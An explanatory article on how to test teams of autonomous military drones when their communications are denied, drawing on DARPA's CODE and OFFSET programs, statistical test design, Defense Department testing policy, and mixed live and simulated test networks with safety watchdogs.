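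Hostile markers disabled many of Raytheon BBN's drones during the November 16 shift. Others finished their tasks or ran low on power, and most of the drones had returned within 15 minutes. A simulated medic then revived the disabled drones, the crew changed the batteries, and the commander sent the drones out again. Reusing them allowed more testing with a limited fleet, but it meant the shift didn't test how well the swarm would have carried on with permanent losses.

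Brown and Adams picked that shift partly because the LTE network had no outages, which left complete logs. The choice suited their study of congestion among the drones, but it means that their detailed analysis provides little information about lost links. On November 17, gusts of up to 29 miles an hour disrupted the flying. In the remaining shifts, the two teams operated together and shared their vehicles' positions, and the logs mixed data from both fleets that the researchers could not easily separate. Nobody had told Raytheon BBN's team about the joint shifts in advance, so it had not adapted its logging.

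This problem would be worse in a trial of lost links, because a central log has gaps exactly when the vehicles are out of contact. Each vehicle should keep its own record, labeled with its team, for the testers to collect after landing.

### What one operator could do

OFFSET's best-supported claim is that one person can command a very large group of robots. Engineers estimate how many similar robots a person can handle with a quantity called fan-out:

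fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it. Earlier research cited by Taranta and colleagues found that one person could handle 8 to 12 robots. If each interaction took ten seconds, a person with 174 robots would have to leave each one alone for 1,730 seconds, or almost 29 minutes, which is longer than the 10 to 20 minutes that Raytheon BBN's small drones could fly on a battery. Northrop Grumman's operator avoided this limit because a single sketched command directed many robots, and one opening plan for the whole swarm needed only nine tactics.

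Neglect time is also close to what a trial of denied communications has to measure, since nobody can attend to vehicles that have lost their link to the operator. The OFFSET teams could have estimated it easily by asking the operator to stop giving commands for a set period and recording when the vehicles stopped doing useful work.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the workload of Raytheon BBN's commander at Fort Campbell. They combined five components of workload into one estimate, which frequently crossed the threshold for overload. The commander still completed the missions, and the researchers concluded that one person can deploy 100 robots of different types. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams added that the overload lasted only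 a few minutes at a time. People can often cope with short bursts of overload, but the commander's success could also mean that the threshold predicts failure poorly.

The term "one operator" excludes the rest of the team. Northrop Grumman's operator worked with a commander, an engineer who diagnosed faulty robots and an officer who ran the field crew. These four held the main roles, and all were experts on the system. Eight or nine others handled logistics, deployment and safety, and an engineer from the radio manufacturer helped with the network.

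The swarm also relied on its link to the human commander. Brown and Adams report that many drones got stuck during the November 16 shift because others blocked their paths. Raytheon BBN's commander told drones to change altitude, stopped tactics that weren't working and assigned new ones, mostly between the fifth and fifteenth minutes. Without a link, those commands would not have reached the drones, which would have kept looking for a clear path until they found one or their batteries ran low.

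### Planned denial and accidental link loss

CODE's testers could switch communication denial on and off, so they could have flown the same mission with and without it and attributed the difference to the links. OFFSET's link trouble was more realistic in some respects because it included dead zones behind concrete and radios that crowded one another out, which a simple simulated outage can miss. But nobody controlled it, so its effects are hard to separate from everything else that happened in the town. A drone that came down beside a building might lose its radio link, get a worse satellite position and move within range of a hostile marker, all within a few seconds.

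Neither DARPA's announcements about CODE nor the results that Taranta and colleagues report for RISE show how a measured loss of contact affected performance. CODE's testers knew when they had denied communications but released no performance figures. The RISE team published performance figures without a matching record of contact, although it had most of what it needed to make one. Every robot regularly sent a "heartbeat" message, and the operator's software treated a robot as out of contact after seven seconds without one. If the team had published how long these gaps lasted and where they occurred, other researchers could have compared robots that did the same job with and without long gaps.

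The size of OFFSET's swarms does not make up for this. Its 174 robots all get their tasks from one program, so, like the 103 Perdix drones, they provide only one test of what happens when that program stops communicating. CODE's six aircraft could provide better evidence if DARPA released the data.

### Trials in 2026

On November 12, 2026, the US Army held a live-fire demonstration at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), one drone dropped smoke on a target. Other drones then launched from an unmanned ground vehicle and struck a target autonomously. Soldiers carried out a separate strike with a drone flown by video. The Army wanted to know whether such equipment could extend a unit's reach, keep soldiers out of danger and cost less.

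Drones can attack autonomously without collaborating, as the aircraft running Greedy Shooter did, so the word "swarms" in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) does not show that the drones collaborated. Defence Industry Europe does not report how many drones took part in the autonomous strike or whether they divided up the work, and it does not mention jamming or lost links.

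The US Air Force has been testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that will fight alongside crewed fighters. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled one from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the drones had flown in formation and practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using Shield AI software. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a similar drone outside the Air Force program, had flown with an F-15EX fighter during the exercise Valiant Shield.

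None of these milestones was achieved with communications denied. Controlling drones from a cockpit requires a working link, and formation flight, as with Perdix, is not enough to show collaboration.

The next opportunity is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida that usually concentrates on military networks and command systems. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, reported on December 3 that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s, the Air Force program's two models, had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to take part. The exercise was scheduled for that month, so there were no results yet. An exercise about networks would be a good place to cut a link and see what the drones do, but the Air Force's announced goals are more basic. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit preparing the drones for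 service, expected a small event and hoped to answer technical questions such as "does the radio work properly?"

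## Choosing the questions, the measures and the number of runs

"The team completes its mission when jammed" is too vague to test. To turn it into a statement that a trial could contradict, a planner has to specify the mission, the condition of the links, the size of the team, the threshold for success and the level of confidence. For example:

*Twelve drones search an area for 20 minutes without contact with their operator, while the links between them lose 40% of messages in bursts that average seven messages. They find at least 80% of the targets in at least 90% of runs, with 95% confidence.*

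The 80% threshold determines whether a run (one complete execution of the scenario) counts as a success, and the 90% threshold sets the share of runs that must succeed. A team that found every target in 85% of its runs and none in the rest would find 85% of targets on average, but it would fall short of this standard because too few of its runs succeeded. At the 95% confidence level, a team whose true success rate was below 90% would pass the test no more than one time in 20.

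The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems advises planners to write requirements that specify what the system should achieve, and to specify how only when the method also matters. In a search, the goal is to find targets. The share of messages delivered helps explain a result, but a drone team might find every target even if half its messages are lost. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also warned that technical measures may not track performance in operations, and recommended revising the measures as testing proceeds.

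Testers can sensibly revise the measures between stages of testing, but revising them after the deciding runs have started lets testers pick whichever measure looks best. If a poor team has a 5% chance of passing on each of ten unrelated measures, its chance of passing on at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Testers also need a written rule for discarding runs in which their own equipment failed. In a lost-link trial, a fault in the test radios can look much like a fault in the autonomy, and testers may be tempted to blame the radios once they know the score.

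### Which conditions to vary

A team will meet many more conditions than one statement can describe. The same guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, threats and teammates can combine in billions to trillions of ways. It also points out that repeating a test under one set of conditions shows how much the results vary under those conditions but reveals little about the others.

The factors most worth varying in tests of lost links are which link fails, how long the gaps last, when the outage begins, whether satellite navigation works, how many drones start, how many go down, whether new targets appear during the outage, and the terrain. Even two settings for each of these eight factors give 256 combinations.

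Design of experiments, the branch of statistics for choosing which combinations to run, reduces the number of runs needed. Six runs can cover every pair of settings at least once, such as long gaps together with new targets. This can expose faults that appear only when two conditions coincide. Sixteen well-chosen runs can estimate the separate effect of each factor on the score, but they can't distinguish the joint effects of some pairs of factors from those of others. If testers suspect that a team copes with lost links or lost drones alone, but not both at once, they need extra runs for that pair.

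### Flying the same scenario with and without links

Testers can measure how much link loss affects performance with a paired design, running each scenario once with the links working and once with them cut. The table shows invented scores for six scenarios with 20 targets each.

| Scenario | Found with links | Found without links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 1 |
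| C | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| F | 16 | 12 | 4 |

The average loss is three targets. If the 12 scores had come from unrelated scenarios, six in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from −2.2 to 8.2 targets, and testers could not rule out that cutting the links had helped. The interval would be that wide because the scenarios differ so much in difficulty. Pairing the runs by scenario removes those differences and narrows the interval to between 1.4 and 4.6 targets. Unrelated scenarios would need about 50 runs in each condition to match this precision, or 100 runs instead of 12.

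In general, with n runs in each condition and a variance of σ² between runs, the variance of the estimated loss is

unrelated scenarios: 2σ²/n

paired scenarios: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the two runs in a pair. The more a scenario's difficulty carries over from one condition to the other, the closer ρ is to 1 and the more runs pairing saves.

In simulation, testers can use the same random numbers for target positions and sensor errors in both runs of a pair, so that only the communication links differ. Paired flights match less closely because the wind shifts and the crew learns where the targets are. Testers should toss a coin before each pair to decide which condition goes first, or the crew's learning will bias the comparison.

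Pairing is less powerful when testers record only success or failure, because pairs with the same outcome in both conditions don't show which condition is better. If the links made no difference, each remaining pair would be equally likely to have its success in either condition. The probability that six such pairs would all have their successes in the same condition is 2 × 0.5^6, or 3%, which meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. With four pairs, the probability is 12.5%, so CODE's final demonstration could not have met the standard even if its testers had flown each of the four runs as a pair.

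A paired design also does not show whether the team is good enough. A team that finds only three of 20 targets, both with and without its links, would show no loss in performance.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

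(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Beyond about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. The statement about the 12 drones therefore needs 29 clean runs.

Testers who demand a perfect record can reject good teams. A team that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If testers instead fly 124 runs and allow two failures, they can still claim an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate, and the same team passes 87% of the time. Either way, they have to fix the number of runs, or a rule for stopping early, before they start, because a team that fails one run in 20 will eventually complete 59 in a row without a failure if the testers keep flying.

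Assuming all four runs in CODE's final demonstration counted as successes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 53%. A team that failed half its missions would still succeed in all four runs one time in 16. If communications were off in only two of the four, the limit for missions without communications is 78%. CODE may have been far more reliable, but four runs are too few to show it.

### Why 20 drones are not 20 trials

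Drones in the same run react to one another, as the Perdix drones did, and share the same software, weather, outage and targets. If the software mishandles a certain kind of outage, it may do so on all 20 drones at once. Counting the up to 20 real and virtual aircraft in each of CODE's four runs as 80 separate flights therefore doesn't justify reducing the upper limit from 53% to 3.7%.

Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation r between the outcomes of drones in the same run. The number of independent drones that would provide as much information is

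20 / (1 + 19r)

If r is 0, the answer is 20. At 0.5 it is only 1.9, and at 1 it is 1. Testers can't estimate r from a run with no failures, because they can't see whether failures cluster. Counting runs is the safe choice, especially when the claim is about the team. Counting drones makes more sense for faults that usually strike one aircraft at a time, such as a broken motor.

Simulated runs can also be less independent than they look. If a simulation always gives the same result from the same random numbers, running it 299 times with those numbers counts as one run.

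### The case against statistical design

In their 2017 paper on CODE's test network, Scheidt and colleagues argued that testers using design of experiments and statistical analysis struggle to produce enough evidence to approve an autonomous system for use. One reason they gave is that the parts of the system's reasoning software depend on one another, which makes it hard to isolate variables. This interdependence hinders explaining a failure more than measuring one, because testers can switch jamming on and off at random and measure the drop in targets found without knowing which part of the software caused it.

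They also pointed out that other decision-makers respond to what an autonomous system does. A test therefore has to allow for their possible responses, which multiplies the number of cases. Fifty-nine clean runs still support a 5% limit, however many missions are possible. But this holds only if the testers draw missions at random from the mix that the team will face, and nobody knows that mix for a future war.

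Their most serious objection is that enemies will watch the system and devise responses that statistical testing can't uncover. A 1% failure rate on randomly chosen missions is little comfort if an enemy can work out what causes the failures and recreate it every time.

### Evidence in stages

Scheidt and colleagues proposed gathering evidence in stages, first from mathematical analysis of the software, then from tests of its parts, simulation and flight, and continuing after the system enters service. The department's guidebook recommends a similar cycle. Testers first run large batches of fast simulations and set aside the conditions in which the system is sure to succeed or fail. They then use their few accurate, expensive tests on the remaining conditions. If the live results disagree with the simulation, they correct the simulation and run the batch again.

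The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed a similar approach through experience. D'Amico and Young (2018) recall in *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* that people often asked the laboratory to "prove" that its autonomy would not break, which led it to rethink how to test such systems. It planned a test with fully simulated actors, used virtual actors to bring in people, and then moved to real hardware.

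The value of simulated runs depends on how much testers trust the simulation. A rough method is to count each simulated run as a fraction of a live run and use the same formula as before. For a team with four clean live runs and 100 clean simulated ones, the upper limit stays at 53% if the simulated runs are given no weight. It falls to 19% if each counts as a tenth of a live run, and to 3% if each counts as a full one. Almost all of the improvement comes from a judgment about the simulation, so testers should publish the weight they chose and their reasons for it.

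Testers can also look for failures deliberately, which partly answers the objection about clever enemies. Software can search a simulation for conditions that make the team fail, and experts can look for dangerous interactions on paper. In one case the guidebook describes, experts analyzed a drone flown by a neural network between its mandatory safety reviews and its flight test. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, and the testers made 49 changes to their procedures. Deliberately searching for failures shows how a system can fail but not how often it will, because the search concentrates on the worst conditions.

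Some failures are too rare to find before a system enters service. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000 runs without a failure, as the table above shows. The guidebook therefore recommends continued monitoring and testing in the field. It also allows weaker evidence about the autonomy if the vehicle carries a proven watchdog, a separate safety program that overrides the autonomy's commands when they are about to break a preset limit. This is reasonable for limits such as a boundary or a minimum altitude. But a watchdog can't help a team find its targets, so a claim about mission success still needs the same number of runs.

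### What the US Defense Department requires

The department requires statistical design and many of these alternatives. According to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a defense information center, the department's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how to do it.

Operational testing judges a system under realistic conditions of use. The main document on operational testing of autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Test organizations must define the range of conditions in which the system will operate and justify their conclusions across that whole range. They must base the amount of testing on risk, use robust statistical analysis, automate repeat tests as far as possible, and record unexpected and emergent behavior. They must also withhold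 some test data from the developers. For a drone team, it would make sense to withhold some patterns of link loss too, so that developers can't tune the software to them.

The manual sets no minimum number of runs and no confidence level. It leaves each program to define adequate testing, so complying with the manual doesn't prove that a trial was large enough. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for it mature. This exclusion would apply to a drone team that learned to cooperate this way.

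The broader rules are Instruction 5000.89, from 2020, and Instruction 5000.98, from December 2024. Under 5000.89, developmental testers start work while the requirements are still being written, to make sure that the key ones are measurable and testable. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* runs to April 2026 and shows no replacement for either instruction. A policy issued by the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, still requires testing under both. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the department has also issued a manual on cyber testing during development.

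The guidebook on autonomous systems, published in September 2025, is advisory, but it notes that department regulations require scientific test design. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has pressed for further changes to weapon testing policy, including involving testers earlier and testing more iteratively. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

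### When the software changes

These calculations assume the software stays the same. Suppose a team completes 59 clean runs, its developers update the software, and the new version completes four. If the update can't affect the mission, the team has 63 clean runs and an upper limit of 4.6% on the failure rate. If the update might have changed everything, the team has four clean runs and a limit of 53%. Counting each old run as a quarter of a new one gives a limit of 15%.

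Developers who fix faults as they find them face the same problem. If they spread 60 runs evenly over 12 versions, the final version gets only five, and even five clean runs support an upper limit of only 45% on its failure rate. The department's guidebook suggests plotting failures over time to show whether the system is improving and to predict when it will be ready. But most models used for these predictions do not account for changes in the environment, so a trend measured with working links may not hold when those links are lost.

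The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalize from particular tests. These changes may well become faster. AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a department strategy that includes rapid model updates and continuous testing. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reported that those procedures took effect on September 8.

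Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the September 2025 guidebook, requires testing autonomous weapons after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work. A new operating state, such as a new behavior after losing contact, needs its own tests. Changes to the rules for moving between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

The guidebook suggests separating critical code from the rest so that minor changes need only minor tests. This is riskier for a drone team than for a single vehicle. A harmless-looking change that lengthens each status report could crowd the radio channel, as heavy message traffic did in OFFSET, and delay the messages the drones use to divide their tasks. Testers should therefore measure radio traffic after every update, including updates to code unrelated to cooperation.

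Testers can run the old and new versions of the software through the same simulated scenarios with the same message losses. If the old version succeeds in a scenario and the new one fails, the update may have broken something. But drones react to one another, so a tiny difference in timing can make two runs diverge. Testers should repeat the scenario with several random seeds before they blame the update.

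## Mixing real and simulated drones in one test

The US Air Force wants at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, but Trevithick and Altman counted only four aircraft headed to the Emerald Flag exercise. A trial of a 30-drone team would need 26 more, as well as an enemy. In their 2017 paper on CODE, Scheidt and colleagues argue that fully testing autonomy requires observing how it responds to hundreds or even thousands of other actors, and that using only live ones would probably be unsafe and too expensive. For example, they ask whether testing a drone's ability to avoid a college student in a hang glider should involve an actual student.

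Real jamming is also hard to arrange. A drone that loses GPS may crash or leave the range, and jamming needs special permission and equipment. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reported that most commercial firms can't access test areas with the conditions their products might face in the field.

CODE's testers wanted real drones to respond to real and simulated actors at the same time. Simulating everything works well early in development but doesn't show whether the software can handle a real aircraft. A real drone with a simulated sensor would detect only simulated trucks.

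### How the White Force Network works

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the White Force Network for CODE by extending an earlier test system, Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE). The network has one part on the ground and another on each drone. The airborne part sits between the autonomy software and the rest of the aircraft, so testers can change or delete any message, sensor reading or command that passes between the two.

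A program on the ground, called the synthetic forces generator, tracks all the actors. Live drones report their positions by radio, and the generator moves matching copies of them through a simulated battle that also contains virtual drones, jammers and trucks. It works out which actors could detect or jam one another, then sends each live drone only the events that could affect it. For example, if a drone's sensors reach one kilometer, it receives nothing about trucks farther away.

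If a simulated jammer has a range of five kilometers, a live drone within that range still receives its teammates' messages by radio, but its onboard software deletes or delays them before the autonomy can read them. Normal delivery resumes when the drone leaves. The software interferes only with reception, so a drone near the jammer can still send reports to teammates farther away. One drone may therefore register contact while the other does not. This is realistic because jamming drowns out signals at the receiver.

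The same software adds messages from virtual teammates, which run the real CODE software on ground computers. The live drone's autonomy receives these messages in the same stream as those from real aircraft.

To insert a simulated truck, the ground program first checks whether the drone's camera could detect it, given the camera's direction and performance and the truck's position and visibility. If so, the program sends the truck's identity and location to the drone. The airborne software adds these to the drone's list of detections after automatic target recognition, the step that turns raw images into tracked targets. Inserting the truck before that step would require drawing it convincingly into live video.

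Testers also have to hide real targets that have been destroyed in simulation. If a simulated missile destroys a real truck, the truck stays on the range and the drones will keep finding it. The ground program therefore sends the truck's identifier to the airborne software, which deletes any later detection that carries it. This works only if the recognition software gives the truck the same identifier every time. If the truck leaves the camera's view and gets a new identifier when it returns, a drone may attack it again, and testers could mistake the error for poor coordination.

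CODE's flights at China Lake in April and May 2017 used the network to deny communications and GPS. Inserting and hiding targets was planned for the next phase. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program’s Success* describes a final demonstration in February 2019 with six live drones, 24 simulated teammates, and simulated targets and threats. DARPA had put the number of virtual aircraft at up to 14, and neither account explains the difference.

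### Why late data spoils a run

CODE required the network to inject sensor and radio events more than 50 times a second, or at least once every 20 milliseconds. In that time, a drone flying at 30 meters a second moves 60 centimeters, and a camera turning at 60 degrees a second turns 1.2 degrees. If the data arrived half a second late, the drone would have moved 15 meters and the camera would have turned 30 degrees. The autonomy might then detect a truck where the camera was no longer pointing.

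Delays can also create false failures of teamwork. Suppose a truck is destroyed, and the network delivers the update to one drone half a second later than to its teammate. If the drone with the late update attacks the truck in the meantime, the log will show a duplicated attack, even though both drones acted correctly on the information they had. If the network keeps deleting messages for two seconds after a drone leaves the jammer's range, the team will seem two seconds slower to recover than it is.

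A radio link can't reliably carry the whole simulated battle to every drone at that speed, so the ground computers simulate the large battle with simple movement models and send positions up to the drones. The airborne software simulates nearby actors quickly and in detail. It has the current direction of the drone's camera, which the ground computers receive only after a delay.

The choice of network protocol matters for the same reason. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes TACE's original link, which sent safety messages first, so an emergency stop never waited for more than one other message to finish. The link also stored messages during an outage and sent them once the connection returned. This is useful for a log, but a stored target position is out of date by the time it arrives. The White Force Network used a protocol that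 drops any message it can't deliver on time.

In the 2017 set-up, the airborne test software ran on the same computer as the autonomy, so a complicated scenario could slow both. Injected events were therefore most likely to arrive late when the autonomy had the most to decide. Testers can check for this by recording when each event should have reached the autonomy and when it did.

### Simulating the loss of GPS

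The network treats a drone as having lost GPS when it comes within a set straight-line distance of a simulated jammer. The ground computers generate a growing position error, and the airborne software adds it to the positions that the autonomy receives. The autopilot keeps the true GPS position, because a false one could make the aircraft crash.

This solves the safety problem, but the test can then score software that misses a navigation error above software that corrects it. Suppose a drone is flying east toward a target 1,000 meters from its starting point, and the network reports its position as 80 meters farther east than it is. If the autonomy software doesn't detect the error, it will command a flight to the 1,000-meter mark, and an autopilot with true GPS will go to exactly the right place. If the software does detect the error, perhaps by recognizing a landmark, it will command a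 flight to 1,080 meters to compensate, and the autopilot will overshoot the target.

The network prevents this with a command filter, which subtracts the injected error from each waypoint before the autopilot receives it.

| | Waypoint the autonomy orders | Where the drone goes without the filter | Where the drone goes with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy does not notice the error | 1,000 m | 1,000 m, on target | 920 m, 80 m short |
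| Autonomy notices and corrects for it | 1,080 m | 1,080 m, 80 m too far | 1,000 m, on target |

With the filter, the drone goes where it would have gone if GPS had failed. But the filter has to use the current error. If the error grows to 100 meters during the flight and the filter still subtracts 80, the test itself adds a 20-meter error.

The simulated error also has to resemble the real one. The White Force Network drew its errors from an exponential distribution. In a real inertial system, the error depends on the sensors and on how the drone has flown. A constant error of *a* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*at*² after *t* seconds, so an error of 0.01 meters per second squared puts the position off by 18 meters after one minute and 450 meters after five. A trial whose simulated errors grow more slowly will make the team's coordination look better than it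 is.

Testers also need to keep the true position from reaching the autonomy by another route. Camera images are likely to leak it, because drones often tag them with the aircraft's location. The Tigersharks carried a video encoder that paired images with their data in a form the network could alter.

### The watchdog and the real control link

In CODE, the autonomy software sent its commands through a watchdog, a small separate computer that checked them against a list of allowed commands and blocked any others, such as the command to terminate the aircraft. The watchdog also translated commands from a NATO standard format into the autopilot's own format, so a command that bypassed it could not have worked.

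TACE's watchdog monitors what the aircraft is doing, because a list of allowed commands can't stop every dangerous one. An ordinary order to fly to a waypoint, for example, is dangerous if another drone is already there. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D’Amico and colleagues, 2018) lists the limits the watchdog enforced in tests at Edwards Air Force Base: boundaries and no-go areas, distance from other aircraft, the aircraft's own limits (such as bank angle), and loss of the ground link. When a drone breaks a limit, the watchdog takes control away from the autonomy and can send the drone to circle at a safe point. The test director then decides whether to resume, repeat or abandon the run. The Edwards team put the watchdog and the autonomy on separate processors so that a fault in the autonomy could not disable both.

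In one of the ten Edwards scenarios, two small Lynx drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and sent its position to the other, which flew over to join in. The second drone came too close to the first, so the watchdog stopped the tracking and sent them to different circling points. Because drones that cooperate as intended can trigger the watchdog, a trial of teamwork has to allow for interruptions that would be rare with a single drone. Testers should stop scoring teamwork when the watchdog takes over, but the interruptions are useful evidence about whether a team obeys its limits.

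TACE's watchdog runs on the aircraft and works without the ground link, but it intervenes if that link is lost. Captain Riley Livermore, who led autonomy work for the test unit at Edwards, included lost communications among the events that make TACE stop the autonomy's commands and send the drone to a safe location (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*).

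CODE had a similar safeguard, a device called the F-box, which monitored the main control link between each Tigershark and its ground station. If that link failed for longer than a set time, the F-box disconnected the autonomy from the aircraft so that the normal procedures for restoring contact could take over.

A real loss of the control link would therefore have ended the experiment. When testers denied communications, the autonomy stopped receiving messages, but the pilots could still reach the aircraft. That is a sensible way to fly unproven software, and it provides evidence about what the software decides without messages. But a drone meant for combat without communications can't have a switch that disconnects its autonomy whenever the control link fails. Engineers would have to remove or change that switch, so the combat system would differ from the one that flew at China Lake.

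Each Tigershark also had a second radio, which connected it to the other drones in a mesh network and carried both the team's messages and the test network's. If that radio really failed, the drone would lose contact with its live and virtual teammates and stop receiving updates about simulated threats, all at once. To distinguish such a failure from simulated jamming, each drone has to record both the messages its radio received and those the test software let through.

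### What a simulated outage leaves out

A fixed jamming range ignores how far away the teammate is. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a teammate 400 meters away is 400 times as strong as the signal from one eight kilometers away. Real jamming might drown out the distant teammate and leave the nearby one audible, but the White Force Network's rule would delete messages from both. A team that responded to jamming by moving closer together would get no benefit in the test, even though this might work well in combat. The rule can also understate the effect of jamming on a team that is spread out.

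The network also deletes messages only after the radio has received them, so the radio itself is never jammed. It can still exchange routing information and relay messages for other drones during the simulated outage, so a jammed drone may keep two parts of the team connected when it shouldn't. Testers can correct for this by also deleting every message whose only route passes through a jammed drone. Recovery times are also likely to be too short, because communication resumes immediately when the simulated outage ends. After real jamming, the radios may first have to find one another again and rebuild their routes.

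A mostly virtual team also puts less strain on the radio network. A team of 6 live drones and 24 virtual ones has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, but only 15 are pairs of real aircraft. If every drone sent 12 messages a second, as in the Naval Postgraduate School's 2015 flight, 30 real aircraft would transmit 360 a second from 30 moving antennas, while six would transmit 72. The ground station might send the other 288, but messages from one transmitter can't collide with one another, and their strength depends on the distance to the ground station rather than on the virtual drones' simulated positions. Such a test could easily miss the congestion that crippled OFFSET's early mesh network.

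Inserting finished detections leaves out the errors a real sensor makes, such as missing a truck in shadow or identifying a rock as a truck. Suppose two drones must confirm each target, and each drone's recognition software succeeds on 80% of passes. If the errors are independent, both drones succeed on the first attempt only 64% of the time, and the other 36% of cases require more flying and more messages. If the inserted detections are perfect, every first attempt succeeds. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring the real sensor's misses, false alarms and position errors, then adding similar errors to the inserted detections.

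Virtual teammates also tend to be unrealistically reliable. They launch on time, and gusts don't blow them off course. Brown and Adams report that in the simulator for Raytheon BBN's OFFSET swarm, batteries lasted 22 minutes for one type of drone and 30 for another, while the team's real drones managed between 10 and 20. If a virtual drone stays up too long, the test can miss a weakness in how the team replaces members that have to leave. Running the real autonomy software, as CODE's virtual drones did, makes a teammate's decisions realistic but does not reproduce physical problems such as a worn battery.

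### OFFSET's virtual robots

OFFSET's teams used virtual robots mainly to add more vehicles. Adams and colleagues report that Raytheon BBN used a total of about 200 real vehicles and 250 simulated ones over the program. Simulated vehicles could also replace real drones when winds were high. At the final experiment, DARPA listed the use of virtual robots alongside physical ones among the advances.

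Raytheon BBN's virtual drones and the real ones did not get in each other's way, so adding virtual drones made the swarm larger without making it more crowded. In the mission plan that Brown and Adams studied, no tactic mixed real and virtual vehicles. That made the virtual ones easy to remove from the analysis, but the plan therefore did not test whether the two kinds could work together on a task.

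Northrop Grumman's team had to choose between simulating robots realistically and simulating many of them. Taranta and colleagues found that one computer could run only about ten simulated robots with the real robot software and simulated sensors. For larger swarms, they wrote a simpler simulation that could run more than 100. Its robots moved around the map and imitated the expected results of common tasks, without running the real software. If an operator ordered a task that a simple robot could not imitate, the system could replace that robot with a detailed one during the mission. By the usual definitions, the simpler robots are constructive rather than virtual. They are useful for developing a tactic, but their success isn't evidence that the robots' own software works.

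The team also flew real drones with a simulated through-wall scanner. At Joint Base Lewis-McChord, the drones flew around real buildings while software generated the floor plans and detected the simulated soldiers that a scanner might have found. The results included uncertainty similar to what the developers expected from a real scanner, which made them more realistic than perfect detections.

### Checking a mixed test against live flight

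Before the first scored run, testers can fly with the test software installed but injecting nothing, then repeat the flight without it. If the drones behave differently, the software is affecting the result. The comparison can also catch set-up mistakes such as a blocked port, which can look just like a jammed radio. Scheidt and colleagues report that keeping firewalls, ports and operating systems configured consistently was one of the biggest challenges in CODE's 2017 flights.

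Testers then need to confirm that each outage happened as planned. The White Force Network recorded every CODE drone's position relative to the active jammers for this purpose. Comparing the messages entering and leaving the filter is a stronger check, because a software fault can let messages through even when a drone is inside the jammer's range.

Testers can replay a live run in simulation afterward. Scheidt and colleagues' 2015 paper proposes doing this with the same simulation tools used before the flight, adjusted to match the conditions during the flight. At the time, testers could use TACE to compare what the drone did, but not yet to explain why.

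Brown and Adams ran such a replay 20 times in simulation, using the mission plan from the November 16 shift at Fort Campbell with the virtual vehicles removed. The real drones had 31 new blockages at the start of the mission, while the simulation averaged 38 with a standard deviation of 9.4. The real swarm had 195 blockages of under 30 seconds, and the simulation averaged 203 of up to 30 seconds. The correlation between the real and simulated shifts was 0.82 for the timing of blockages and 0.996 for the spread of their durations.

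These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A simulation that produced exactly twice as many blockages as the live test in every minute would still have a correlation of 1. Most blockages in both data sets were also very short, which almost guarantees a high correlation for durations. A more informative check is whether the live result could plausibly be one of the simulated ones. If the simulation were perfect, the live result would fall outside the range of 20 simulated runs 2 times in 21, or about 10% of the time. With 39 simulated runs, the chance drops to 5%. But a simulation whose results vary wildly will pass this check too easily, so testers should also report how wide the range is.

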